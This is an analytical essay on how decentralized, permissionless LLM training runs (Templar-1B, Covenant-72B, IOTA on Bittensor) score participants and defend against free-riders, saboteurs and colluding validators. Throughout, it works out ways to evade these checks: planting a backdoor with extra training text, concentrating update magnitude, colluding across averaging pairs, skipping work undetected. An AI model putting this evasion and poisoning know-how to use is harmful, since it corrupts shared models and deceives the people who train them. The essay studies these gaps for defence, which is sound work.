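This takes about four minutes for a top participant, which the validator checks every round. Recovery takes much longer because μ rises only after full evaluations. If γ is 0.9 and the participant passes every time, it needs 12 evaluations to get back to 0.8, which would take about 14 hours with 250 participants. The rule removes dead machines quickly, but it also heavily penalizes honest participants for brief connection faults.

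A free-rider could pass all the fast checks without doing any training, by keeping its copy of the model current and uploading meaningless numbers in the right format. Only the full evaluation would show that the numbers were useless.

### From scores to pay and a place in the average

The validator turns the scores into shares of the reward:

$$x_p = \frac{(\mathrm{PeerScore}_p - \min \mathrm{PeerScore})^2}{\sum_k(\mathrm{PeerScore}_k - \min \mathrm{PeerScore})^2}$$

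Lidin and colleagues square the scores to encourage the owner of ten GPUs to produce one excellent update instead of splitting the GPUs among ten accounts and producing ten ordinary ones. The single account earns more than the ten combined only if its score, measured from the lowest on the subnet, is more than about 3.2 times each of theirs (the square root of 10). They do not show that ten times the computing power raises a score that much.

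Subtracting the lowest score keeps negative numbers out of the calculation of shares, but it can also reward people who do nothing. Suppose the lowest score is −6. An honest participant who scores 24 is 30 points above it, and a copier who scores 0 is 6 points above it. Squaring these differences gives 900 and 36, so the copier earns 4 percent as much as the honest participant. An account that has never uploaded anything also has a score of 0, so according to the published formula it would earn the same as the copier until a newcomer took its place.

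The rule for changing the model is much stricter than the rule for pay. Gauntlet averages the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight and discards the rest. If one of the 15 becomes unreliable, the next in line takes its place.

This selection probably took more resources than any other protection in the run. Learn Bittensor reports that about 200 GPUs took part. If each GPU belonged to a separate participant, more than 90 percent of the updates in every round went unused, although the network paid for them. In BTARD's tests, validators used a far smaller share of the computing power.

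### How the average limited bad updates

Templar-1B kept only the sign of the final average, but one very large update could still outweigh all the others in that average. Lidin and colleagues therefore scaled each compressed update to a length of 1 before averaging. They expected honest updates to have similar lengths anyway, since all participants trained on random samples of the same collection. They report, without giving figures, that scaling greatly reduced the effect of bad updates and did not slow learning in a simulation with only honest participants.

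The scaling matters all the more because the LossScore does not detect oversized updates. The validator reduces an update to its signs before testing it, and multiplying an update by 1,000 does not change any signs, so a good update would get the same score after being enlarged that much. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless write that badly scaled updates "will often receive poor loss scores".

As with norm clipping, an attacker can still concentrate the permitted length in a few places. DeMo represents an update as a set of wave patterns. If 14 honest participants each spread a length of 1 evenly over the same *n* patterns and agree on every sign, together they give each pattern a strength of 14/√*n*. An attacker that puts the same length into only *m* patterns gives each a strength of 1/√*m*. The attacker outweighs the others on those patterns if *m* is smaller than *n*/196, so it can control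 about half a percent of the patterns in every round even when all 14 oppose it. Honest participants rarely agree that closely, so the real share could be larger.

Lidin and colleagues considered more sophisticated defenses from federated learning but rejected them because many add considerable overhead or slow learning. The overhead is not always large, since BTARD's clipping took little time. Templar-1B's buckets also already gave everyone access to the individual updates that such methods need.

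Compression provides a better argument, at least against the median. Each participant sends only the strongest patterns in each block and in effect sends zero for the others. The median of 15 values is then zero unless at least eight participants send the same pattern with the same sign, so taking the median would have discarded most of what the participants had learned.

### The two gaps its designers admitted

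Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can do harm with a single bad update before its score falls. They give the example of an update large enough to disrupt the average even if it enters only once. Scaling the updates prevents this, and taking the sign limits the damage from any other single update, so honest training would probably repair it.

An attacker that continues for many rounds is more dangerous. With 250 participants, the validator would fully evaluate a given participant in only 2 percent of rounds. It would have a 13 percent chance of never fully evaluating that participant in 100 rounds, which take more than two hours. An attacker with eight accounts among the top 15 could outvote the others on most weights throughout that time. Those accounts would first have to earn good scores, much as newcomers in BTARD must pass a probation period. But unlike BTARD, Gauntlet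 does not ban a participant for a single proven offense.

Lidin and colleagues also admit that the scores do not detect all malicious behavior. They give no example, but a backdoor would be one. An attacker could train on its assigned batch plus some text containing the planted behavior, then submit an update that improves the model on ordinary text and would therefore pass both tests. In BTARD, a validator that repeated the assigned work would notice the difference, but Gauntlet allows the extra text because it is meant to reward people who train on more of it.

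Lidin and colleagues recognize that participants may send faulty updates in good faith while trying to earn more. The LossScore measures improvement in the current round, so someone who adjusts the training settings to maximize it may choose settings that are worse for the model in the long run.

### What the run achieved

The run lasted 20,000 rounds, or about 19 days if each round took 84 seconds. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of the same size with AdamW in the conventional way, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round. They also listed the published results of a DeMo model that Peng and colleagues had trained on different text. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers on tests of common sense and elementary science:

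| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100 to 200 billion | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B learned faster per round than the AdamW model during the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards worked and that participants processed extra text or improved their settings. The researchers could not count the tokens, because participants reported only their updates. By the highest estimate, Templar-1B used two thirds more text than the AdamW model to reach about the same results.

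The comparison shows that a group of unvetted participants could train a respectable small model. There was no second run without the protections, so the comparison cannot measure how much they hindered training. These benchmarks also could not reveal a backdoor.

In separate simulations, Lidin and colleagues tested whether the ratings distinguished between participants. One participant processed the usual 400,000 tokens per round and another processed 800,000. A third stopped for three rounds and then continued from its outdated copy of the model. The raw scores varied widely from round to round, but the ratings soon put the participant that processed more text clearly ahead and the outdated one behind. The report describes no simulations with a copier or a saboteur, and it does not give the number of live participants who received penalties.

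### The Christmas Day attack and other gaming

Learn Bittensor gives the clearest account of an attack on the live system. One Christmas Day, someone discovered that updates with very large values could disrupt the entire subnet. The developers stayed awake for 48 hours to fix it, then strengthened the defenses. The operators of sahajBERT, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche had reported no deliberate attack of this kind.

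The profile gives neither the year nor a source. But it describes an 8-billion-weight run as a future plan, and the team had moved on to 72 billion weights by September 2025, so the attack probably happened in December 2024 or earlier. If so, it may have hit a test run rather than the 20,000 rounds described in the May 2025 report. Lidin and colleagues do not mention the incident, but they use an oversized update as their example of a single bad contribution, and scaling every update to the same length is the obvious remedy.

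Other participants tried to get paid for less work. Some did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept getting paid for a while because of that score. The fast checks make this less profitable, because the score of a participant that uploads nothing falls by a quarter at each check. Learn Bittensor also describes participants who copied updates from other people's buckets, but it does not report how many did this, how much they earned or how many the validators caught.

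### Stake and the leading validator

The scores are only as trustworthy as the validators who assign them. On Bittensor, a validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have deposited. Several validators can score the same miners, and a procedure called Yuma consensus combines their results into one set of payments. For each miner *j*, it finds the highest score that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support:

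$$\overline{W}_j = \max\left\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\right\}$$

Here *W*ᵢⱼ is the score from validator *i*, *S*ᵢ is that validator's share of the total stake, and κ is normally 0.5. Yuma consensus reduces any higher score to this limit. Suppose that validators with 40 and 35 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.10 and 0.12, while an accomplice with the remaining 25 percent gives it 0.60. The limit is 0.12, because that is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake met or exceeded. The accomplice's score is therefore cut to 0.12, which lowers the miner's stake-weighted total from 0.232 to 0.112. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a validator that scores a miner too generously can also lose some of its own income.

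Bittensor acknowledges that this works only while honest validators hold most of the stake. If the accomplice in the example held half the stake, the limit would become 0.60.

Yuma consensus governed only the payments. For Templar-1B, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of the top 15 participants and the checkpoints from which newcomers started. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggested that later versions could decentralize both tasks. Participants could run different software, but anyone who averaged a different set of updates would end up with a different model and eventually fail the synchronization check.

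A dishonest leading validator could therefore have excluded honest participants, filled the list with accomplices or given newcomers an altered model. The public buckets would have made some of this detectable. An outsider who had saved an early checkpoint and the later averaged updates could have rebuilt the model and compared it with the official copy. The updates were practical to store because they contain only a direction for each weight. At one bit per weight, a round takes up 150 megabytes, compared with 4.8 gigabytes for the whole model at 32 bits. But Lidin and colleagues do not describe any way for the other participants to overrule the leading validator, even if they detected dishonesty.

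Since stake consists of tokens, a wealthy attacker could try to buy the leading position. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that stake strongly predicted earnings while good performance brought only weak rewards. That result covers the whole network and may not hold for Templar's subnet.

The leading validator can also break down. The team, which later took the name Covenant AI, kept the same arrangement for its 72-billion-weight run. *Checkpoint-One*, the team's progress report on that run, says that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave participants out of sync with the model.

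## Covenant-72B: the same scoring at 72 billion parameters

On 12 September 2025, the Templar team, by then called Covenant AI, began training a model 60 times the size of Templar-1B. The run used the same Bittensor subnet and scoring system, Gauntlet, and again let people join without approval. The team published the results in March 2026 in *Covenant-72B*. The finished model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

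The team counted 70 account numbers on the blockchain whose updates entered the model. It reports this as at least 70 participants because an account can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several accounts, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate parties.

### What it cost to take part

Templar-1B's rounds were long enough for a single H100 to keep up. For Covenant-72B, the team expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, a newer GPU with more memory. Every participant had to hold the whole model, along with the gradient and AdamW's two running averages for each weight. At 32 bits per number, these take up 1,164 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s but less than the roughly 1,440 on eight B200s.

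Covenant AI wrote in its progress report that anyone could join but needed a machine with eight B200s "to be competitive". A slower machine processes less text in the time allowed, so its updates rank lower and may never enter the average. A node with eight H100s had cost INTELLECT-1's sponsors around $20 an hour. Even at that price, a participant who stayed for all 6,190 rounds, or about 91 days, would have paid about $44,000 and received tokens of uncertain value.

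The run was therefore open to companies and wealthy enthusiasts but not to most people who own a GPU. *Agora* (2026) reports that Pluralis-8B, a much smaller model, drew 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs. Covenant AI said it was working to reduce the requirements for participants.

Expensive hardware also makes it expensive for an attacker to earn places in the average by honest work. A typical round has about 17 updates, so an attacker needs nine nodes, or 72 B200s, for a majority. But a single node supplied 6 percent of the average, a larger share than in the backdoor test by Sun and colleagues, where the attacker controlled one client in 30. A participant that copies updates needs no B200s, only enough memory to keep its copy of the model current.

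### How compression makes checking cheaper

Templar-1B's participants exchanged updates at every step. For the larger model the team developed SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's long stretches of local training with a selection step like DeMo's. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps and computes its pseudo-gradient Δ. It adds this to *e*, a store of everything it has not yet sent:

$$e \leftarrow 0.95\,e + \Delta$$

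The participant sends the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096 in *e* and subtracts them from the store. It rounds each number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to give its position in the block. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, and an update for the whole model shrinks by a factor of 146, from 291 gigabytes to 2.

This reduces quality only slightly. In a test on a model with 512 million weights, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports a final error of 2.70 for SparseLoCo, 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training. The store of unsent changes seems to serve the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum.

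A validator has to download an update before scoring it. SparseLoCo compresses the submissions in an average round from 7 terabytes to about 49 gigabytes. The validator also has 20 minutes between exchanges, whereas a whole round of Templar-1B lasted 84 seconds. Compression does not shorten the loss test, but with fewer participants than in Templar-1B, the validator could test each one more often. If it still scored five per round, it tested each participant about every fifth round, compared with every fiftieth in Templar-1B.

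The store of unsent changes complicates the test for copied work. An unsent change takes about 13 rounds to lose half its strength, so each update reflects many earlier batches as well as the one the validator assigned for that round. This probably narrows the gap between an honest update's scores on assigned text and random text.

### What changed in the defenses

Templar-1B scaled every update to the same length and kept only the sign of each number in the final average. SparseLoCo subtracts the average itself, so larger numbers in it change the model more, which taking the sign had prevented.

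The remaining limit scales updates relative to their median length. Suppose 19 honest updates have lengths close to 1 and an attacker sends one with a length of 1,000. The mean length is about 51, but the median is still about 1, so scaling shrinks the attacker's update to about the length of the others. The median stays within the range of honest lengths as long as attackers send fewer than half of the updates.

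Without the sign, however, an attacker gains more by concentrating the permitted length on a few weights. An honest update has about 1.1 billion entries. If they are all the same size, an attacker who puts the same total length into 10,000 weights can make each entry 337 times as large. After averaging with 16 other updates, each chosen weight still moves 20 times as far as an ordinary entry would move it without averaging. The file format apparently allows this, because each sender supplies the four values that its 2-bit codes stand for, and three of them can be zero. The loss test would catch such an update only if it damaged the model on ordinary text.

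The rule against copying appears stricter than in Templar-1B. According to *Covenant-72B*, a participant whose update improves the model more on random text than on its assigned text "receives a negative score", whereas in Templar-1B one such result only lowered a running average. The report does not give a formula, so this may be the same rule described more briefly. If the penalty was immediate, it would also have hit honest participants in unlucky rounds. Assigned batches could also overlap, so a participant could pass the test by copying an update from someone with much the same batch.

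The number of updates in each average rose from 15 to a maximum of 20. The team also set the rewards so that there would always be slightly more active participants than places, with a replacement ready for anyone who dropped out. This mainly protects against crashes, but it also means the validator can reject a suspicious update without leaving a place empty.

### Why almost a third of the updates went unused

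On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and 16.9 updates entered the model. The other 7.5, or 31 percent, went unused, a far smaller share than in Templar-1B, where it was probably above 90 percent. The team attributes the exclusions to failed checks, low quality and suspected copying but does not say how many were due to each.

The limit of 20 explains some of them. With 24.4 submissions for at most 20 places, an average of at least 4.4 per round had to go unused however good they were. But the limit did not necessarily cause that many exclusions. In any round with fewer than 20 accepted updates there were places free, so the validator must have turned down the rest for some other reason. Two invented patterns, both with the reported averages, show how little the averages reveal:

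| Pattern | Submitted | Accepted | Excluded by the limit | Excluded by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds alike | 24.4 | 16.9 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Half the rounds busy, half quiet | 35 or 13.8 | 20 or 13.8 | 7.5 on average | 0 |

The actual pattern was probably somewhere between these two. The team describes participation as close to 20 throughout, which does not fit the second pattern. Yet midway through the run, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps because there were too few participants to reach the planned number of tokens on schedule. The 31 percent therefore does not measure attempted cheating, and even the exclusions by the checks could include many caused by slow uploads and faulty machines.

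Some participants on the subnet looked for shortcuts. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that when the company launched its next competition, Crusades, miners "broke" the first version within a day.

### What the utilization figure leaves out

The team reports a compute utilization of 94.5 percent, based on rounds of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1's exchanges took about eight minutes. But the calculation counts every participant's 20 minutes as useful. If all the unused updates came from full rounds of training, only 65 percent of the participants' time (94.5 percent of 16.9/24.4) went into the model, and the discarded work would have covered another half a trillion tokens. The real loss was smaller, because copiers and broken machines did less than a full round's work. The 20 minutes are also a fixed window, so if a fast machine finished its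 30 steps early, its waiting time would still count as training.

The 70 seconds also doesn't fit the bandwidth the team reports, which is at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads at each node. At those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte update takes more than two minutes and downloading 19 others takes ten, which would put utilization near 60 percent. The numbers roughly fit if the team meant megabytes, but then participants needed connections eight times as fast as stated, which most homes don't have.

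### What good scores can show

The team compared the model with K2, a 65-billion-weight model from the LLM360 project, and with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Both came from ordinary data centers. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
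| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |

Part of the lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, came from the last 90 rounds, in which participants trained on selected high-quality text. Before that, the score was 62.5, lower than both data-center models' scores. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* described Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

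These scores are good evidence against wholesale sabotage or free-riding, because a model trained largely on random or hostile updates would not have kept up with K2. They are weak evidence about smaller harms, because the models differ in their data and training recipes, and nobody trained a second copy of Covenant-72B with only trusted participants. For instance, the error stopped falling late in the run, and the team found that cutting the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped, but did not give a cause. Ordinary optimization trouble is the most likely cause, but a steady supply of slightly harmful updates could have the same effect.

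As with Templar-1B, the scores provide no evidence about backdoors, and the team describes no search for planted behavior in the 72B model. It did release intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who found a backdoor could use them to narrow down when it appeared and which accounts were contributing then, though not necessarily who owned those accounts.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after publishing the results, Covenant AI announced it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor cofounder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that Bittensor presents as belonging to no one. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Steeves had cut off the newly issued tokens that pay for work on Covenant AI's subnets, stopped the team from moderating its own channels, shut down its subnet infrastructure and sold tokens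 to pressure the company. The price of TAO fell 15 percent within two hours.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported him as saying that he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which lowered their share of new tokens as any other sale would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts. He also said the subnets had not been running and were destroying almost all of their miners' rewards. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* gives some support to that last point. It describes destroying at least 95 percent of rewards as Covenant AI's own policy between training runs, up from 50 percent during the 72B run.

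Three people manage the account that approves upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled all three. Steeves did not answer this broader charge, and the public record does not show whether it is true. But even by Steeves's own description, a large token holder could, just by selling tokens, reduce what a subnet's participants earned.

Events after the exit showed how much control large holdings could bring. TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* reported that Steeves said his side had enough stake to transfer the subnet's ownership keys to developers who had worked for Covenant AI. Within four days of the company's exit, he had replaced Templar's system on Subnet 3 with one called Teutonic and was promising a model with 1 trillion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. Steeves already had ties to Templar. He had coauthored the Gauntlet paper,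 and kaijmorris writes in *Conviction*, a commentary on the dispute, that Steeves had worked on Templar's code and bought Covenant AI's places on the network.

The operator had power over the participants too. In Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026), the investor Astrid Intelligence said that a "prominent subnet operator" had sold much of its holdings when it left, and TAO Daily put Covenant AI's sale at $10 million. Dare said the company would continue its work outside Bittensor. OpenAgents, a rival project with an interest in the story, says in *OAPN #3* that some people connected with Templar's training work have since moved to its network.

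The dispute did not change the finished model, which anyone could already download. In the middle of a run, it could have cut participants' pay and removed the validator that chose the updates and supplied the checkpoints. Gauntlet scores participants but does not protect against the people who operate the validator or own the tokens.

Bittensor responded by letting token holders contest the ownership of a subnet, as Arbos explained in *The V431 Upgrade* (2026). Holders lock the subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, who gains "conviction" as the locked tokens age. About half of the locked amount counts after 30 days and 86 percent after 86 days, according to Learn Bittensor. Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026) limits the rule to subnets at least a year old, and its *Conviction Normalization* (2026) requires a single candidate's conviction to reach 18 percent of the eligible tokens.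 A candidate backed by 36 percent of those tokens could therefore qualify in about a month. The delay would give participants time to notice a takeover, but a buyer with enough money could gain control of the subnet without training anything.

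## IOTA: spot checks and duplicated averaging in a split model

IOTA, which runs on Bittensor's Subnet 9, splits a single model among many machines, so a participant can join with one gaming GPU. Covenant-72B's participants each needed a server with eight B200 GPUs because each held the whole model. Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, adopted the split design after running a contest on the same subnet, which gave participants a reason to keep their best work to themselves.

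### The contest that rewarded hoarding

The contest began in November 2023. Each miner trained a complete model alone and published it on Hugging Face. According to Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024), validators compared the models in pairs on random batches of web text and counted how often each had the lower perplexity. Rewards rose so steeply with this win rate that a model 5 percentage points ahead of another received about 148 times the reward. The best model received about 96 percent of the total.

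A miner who had done no training could download the leading model, change it slightly and submit it as new. To prevent this, validators required a later model to beat an earlier one by at least 0.5 percent. If the leader had a perplexity of 10, a challenger needed one below 9.95.

Now suppose the leader has also trained a model with a perplexity of 9.8. Publishing it would bring almost no extra reward, and rivals could download it and build on it. If the leader waits until someone publishes a model at 9.94, it can then release the better model and retake first place at once. Macrocosmos wrote that the top miner sometimes had a better model in reserve and called this a design flaw, but did not say how often it happened. The company planned to let the 0.5 percent margin shrink over time, which would make a leader easier to overtake. But a miner already collecting 96 percent of the rewards would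 still have little reason to publish an improvement early.

Macrocosmos also knew of ways to publish a model that worked well but resisted further training. A miner could greatly enlarge the weights attached to rarely active neurons. Predictions would hardly change, but the next person to train the model would get enormous gradients. The contest scored models only on prediction error, so it would not have detected this.

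Quinque and colleagues say the contest was replaced in 2025 because of hoarding and because every miner had to fit an entire model on its own hardware. Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different* adds that the contest discarded all work in each step except the winner's.

### How a validator repeats one miner's work

In IOTA, a central program called the orchestrator assigns each miner a section of one or more consecutive layers of the model. Several miners hold the same section. Each batch of text takes a random path with one miner per section, and the miners pass activations along the path through storage buckets. When enough miners have processed a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator signals those that reached the minimum to upload their weights, and miners with the same section average them. The others don't have to wait for slow miners, whose unfinished work isn't counted.

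In the launch version, validators checked miners mainly by repeating their work. At a full synchronization, when miners share their complete weights and optimizer states, a validator copied the state of one miner chosen at random. It then repeated that miner's forward and backward passes on the same inputs and compared the results. At the end of the period, it did the averaging itself and compared its weights and optimizer state with the miner's upload. Miners did not know when a validator was checking them. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating*, a miner that passed received a score equal to the number of activations it had processed.

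Where BTARD's validators demanded identical results, IOTA's compared the two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. Rounding errors barely lower it, but some deliberate changes also have little or no effect. In a list of 2,048 equal numbers, multiplying one of them by 5 leaves a similarity of 0.996. Multiplying the whole list by 1,000 leaves it at exactly 1, because the formula doesn't depend on magnitude. Quinque and colleagues give no passing threshold and mention no separate check on magnitude.

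Because the model is split, an IOTA validator repeats the work on only one section, which takes much less hardware than repeating work in INTELLECT-1 would have. Macrocosmos' *Validating* requires only a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, while an INTELLECT-1 validator would have needed eight H100s. The IOTA validator also starts from the inputs the miner received, so a miner that processed them correctly passes even if an earlier miner on the path sent corrupted activations. This avoids the misplaced blame that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe.

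But a check could take up to an hour, and in Kassab's *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*, the company's founder put the network at 256 nodes. If ten validators each took an hour per check, a given miner would have about a 4 percent chance of being checked in any hour, or one check every 26 hours on average. If the validators' GPUs were as fast as the miners', they would add about 4 percent to the computing power the run used.

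Miners were paid only for their recent scores, so slow checking also made their pay erratic. Quinque and colleagues simulated this and concluded that the network would probably have to synchronize several times an hour for scores to expire in less than ten hours. With ten validators each taking an hour per check, and scores lasting ten hours, only 100 checks would count at any moment. About two thirds of the 256 miners would then have no score, even if they were honest.

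Over time, the rule makes simple free-riding pointless. A miner that trains honestly in half of the periods passes about half of its checks and earns about half the pay. The rule is less of a deterrent to a saboteur who doesn't care about pay, because the launch documents don't describe expelling miners for failing a check.

Validators sent their scores to the orchestrator, which pooled them, and every validator then submitted the same totals to the blockchain. This left no differences between validators for Yuma consensus to correct, although Macrocosmos presents the agreement as an advantage. If one validator had sent false scores to help an accomplice, they would have entered every validator's totals unless the orchestrator filtered them out.

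### Averaging every piece twice

As in BTARD, the miners do the averaging themselves and could falsify the results. IOTA's design guards against this by giving every part of a section's weights to two miners. Quinque and colleagues call the method Butterfly All-Reduce:

1. For the *N* miners that hold a section, the system lists every possible pair, *N*(*N* − 1)/2 in all, and cuts the section's weights into that many pieces.
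2. It assigns the pieces to the pairs at random and tells each miner only about its own.
3. Both members of a pair download every miner's version of their piece, average them and upload the result.
4. If the two results differ, at least one of the pair has made a mistake or cheated.

Suppose miners A, B, C and D hold one section, which gives six pieces, one for each pair. If D falsifies its averages, the results disagree for the pairs AD, BD and CD and agree for AB, AC and BC. D has three disagreements, while each honest miner has one. With two miners, a disagreement would not show which was wrong. Quinque and colleagues illustrate the method with 50 miners, 10 of them deceptive, and the 10 clearly stand out in a grid of all the pairs.

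Miners replicate only the averaging, although Quinque and colleagues also write that every miner's work is replicated by every other miner and that this makes cheats trivial to detect. If a miner uploads poisoned weights and then averages honestly, both members of every pair include the same poisoned numbers, so their results agree. Since each pair receives the individual versions, it could use a median or a clipping rule instead of an ordinary average. Quinque and colleagues mention such methods as a possible extension.

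IOTA's argument that miners cannot collude depends on each miner knowing only its own pieces, but two miners with the same owner can compare their assignments. If one party runs 10 of the 50 miners, it supplies both members of 45 of the 1,225 pairs. It could falsify the pieces assigned to those pairs, 3.7 percent of the section's weights, without causing a disagreement, provided it averaged all its other pieces honestly. In a section with three miners, a party that runs two of them controls a third of the weights.

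Duplication protects better against crashes, because a piece is missing only if both miners fail. When *k* of the *N* miners fail, the missing share is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 5 of 50 miners fail, 0.8 percent of the weights are lost; if 17 fail, 11 percent are lost. (The primer presents an equivalent formula as the share of weights that survives, but its graph and text correctly treat the result as the share lost.) Quinque and colleagues assume that training proceeds normally if about 90 percent of the weights merge, so they put the tolerable failure rate at 35 percent.

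Having two miners average each piece adds traffic. If a section has *N* miners and its weights take up *W* gigabytes, each miner uploads *W*, downloads 2*W* to do its share of the averaging, uploads 2*W*/*N* of results and downloads the finished section, for a total of 4*W* + 2*W*/*N*. With one miner per piece, the total would be 3*W* + *W*/*N*. For 50 miners, duplication therefore adds 34 percent.

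### Finding a bad miner from the losses

Quinque and colleagues also proposed a cheaper check than repeating a miner's work. CLASP, or Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways, uses a record that the orchestrator can keep anyway: which miners processed each sample, and how large the model's error was at the end. For every miner *i*, a validator averages the losses of the samples *S*ᵢ that passed through it:

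$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k\in S_i}\ell_k$$

A bad miner is present on all of its own paths, while an honest miner shares paths with both good and bad miners, so the bad miner's average loss should be unusually high. The idea comes from the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among players according to what each one adds.

The test of CLASP was a simulation that trained no language model. It had five sections with five miners each and drew a random loss for every sample, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A malicious miner on the path raised both figures by 10 percent. With one bad miner and evenly distributed paths, the expected averages are:

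| Miner | Share of its paths that include the bad miner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The bad miner | 100% | 4.95 |
| The other 4 miners in its section | 0% | 4.50 |
| The 20 miners in other sections | 20% | 4.59 |

The bad miner's average is 0.36 above the overall average of 4.59. Its four neighbors in the same section look better than everyone else, because a sample that passes through one of them cannot also pass through the bad miner. Quinque and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation and welcome it, since it makes the outlier easier to see. It would be a drawback if the averages also determined pay, because honest miners would earn more for having a bad miner in their section.

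CLASP needs enough samples to separate the miners on a path. If five samples visit each of the 25 miners exactly once, the bad miner and the four honest miners on its path all have the same average. A 10 percent effect soon becomes clear, but if a careful attacker raises the loss by only 0.01, its average is 0.008 above the overall mean. For that gap to equal three standard errors, about 5,600 samples must pass through the attacker, or 28,000 through the whole network. An attacker that misbehaves only occasionally would take even longer to expose. Like other loss tests, CLASP could also miss a backdoor.

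CLASP also fails if all five miners in a section are bad. Every path then includes one of them, so all 25 miners have an average loss of 4.95. Collusion between sections is another problem. Miners in the last section calculate the loss, so an accomplice there could report a low loss for a bad miner's samples or a high one for an honest competitor's. Quinque and colleagues assume that miners in different sections do not coordinate, because each sees only the activations from its neighbors, but miners with a common owner could exchange sample numbers privately. One remedy in the primer is to have the last miner submit the model's scores for the most likely next tokens, so that validators could recompute the loss. That would stop false reports but would not help against a section full of bad miners.

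### The attack at launch and the checks that followed

CLASP was not in the first release. Macrocosmos promised it soon in both versions of its guide for validators and relied on repeated work in the meantime. It is unclear how well that check performed against real attackers, because the first public run barely started. Cruz, a cofounder of Macrocosmos, recalls in *Orion-100B* that the company launched the run in early June 2025 and opened it to anyone, with a planned model of 15 billion weights split into five sections. It "fell over almost immediately", partly from overload and partly from attacks. Cruz does not describe the attacks or say whether the checks caught any of the attackers. In Kassab's interview, the founder, Will Squires, said the team had been "exploited left, right and centre", but he was speaking of its experience on Bittensor in general.

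In July 2025 the team scaled back to a model with 1.5 billion weights, split into three sections. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it ran more than 700 experiments on this model, using almost 15 trillion tokens in total. Cruz describes these as controlled experiments to make the system faster and more reliable. They were not meant to produce a useful model, and Cruz does not report the number of cheats or how often they were detected.

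The scoring system also changed. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, a later guide, does not mention CLASP or repeating a miner's work, but describes several statistical tests on activations. Validators check whether a miner's output stays coherent from step to step, agrees with that of other miners in its section and has the structure expected from genuine training. They also look for repetition and other signs of faked work. These tests probably take less computing than repeating a whole period, but comparing miners with each other is useful only while most miners in a section are honest.

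The original design paid for backward passes, but the later system scores only the forward pass. The backward pass normally takes about twice the computation of the forward pass, so a miner that skipped it could save around two thirds of the work. It could send meaningless gradients back along the path and upload its old weights unchanged. At each synchronization it would receive fresh weights from the others, so its activations would still match theirs. Macrocosmos describes the tests only in outline, and the software may include a check that prevents this.

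Miners with low scores earn less but are not always removed. Depending on the run, the orchestrator removes nobody, everyone below a set score, or, after each period, a fixed number of the lowest scorers, some of whom may be honest. Macrocosmos can also remove a miner by hand or ban all of an owner's miners at once. A miner that crashes can restart immediately the first time. Later restarts are delayed, starting at 5 seconds and roughly doubling to a maximum of about 5 minutes, and the delays vary randomly so that a large group doesn't reconnect all at once.

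TAO Daily's *Training at Home Launch* reported that Training at Home, a version of IOTA for personal computers, also checks that each device runs the correct software. The article did not explain how, and such a check is hard to enforce on a machine its owner controls.

### From 48 rented GPUs to 128 strangers

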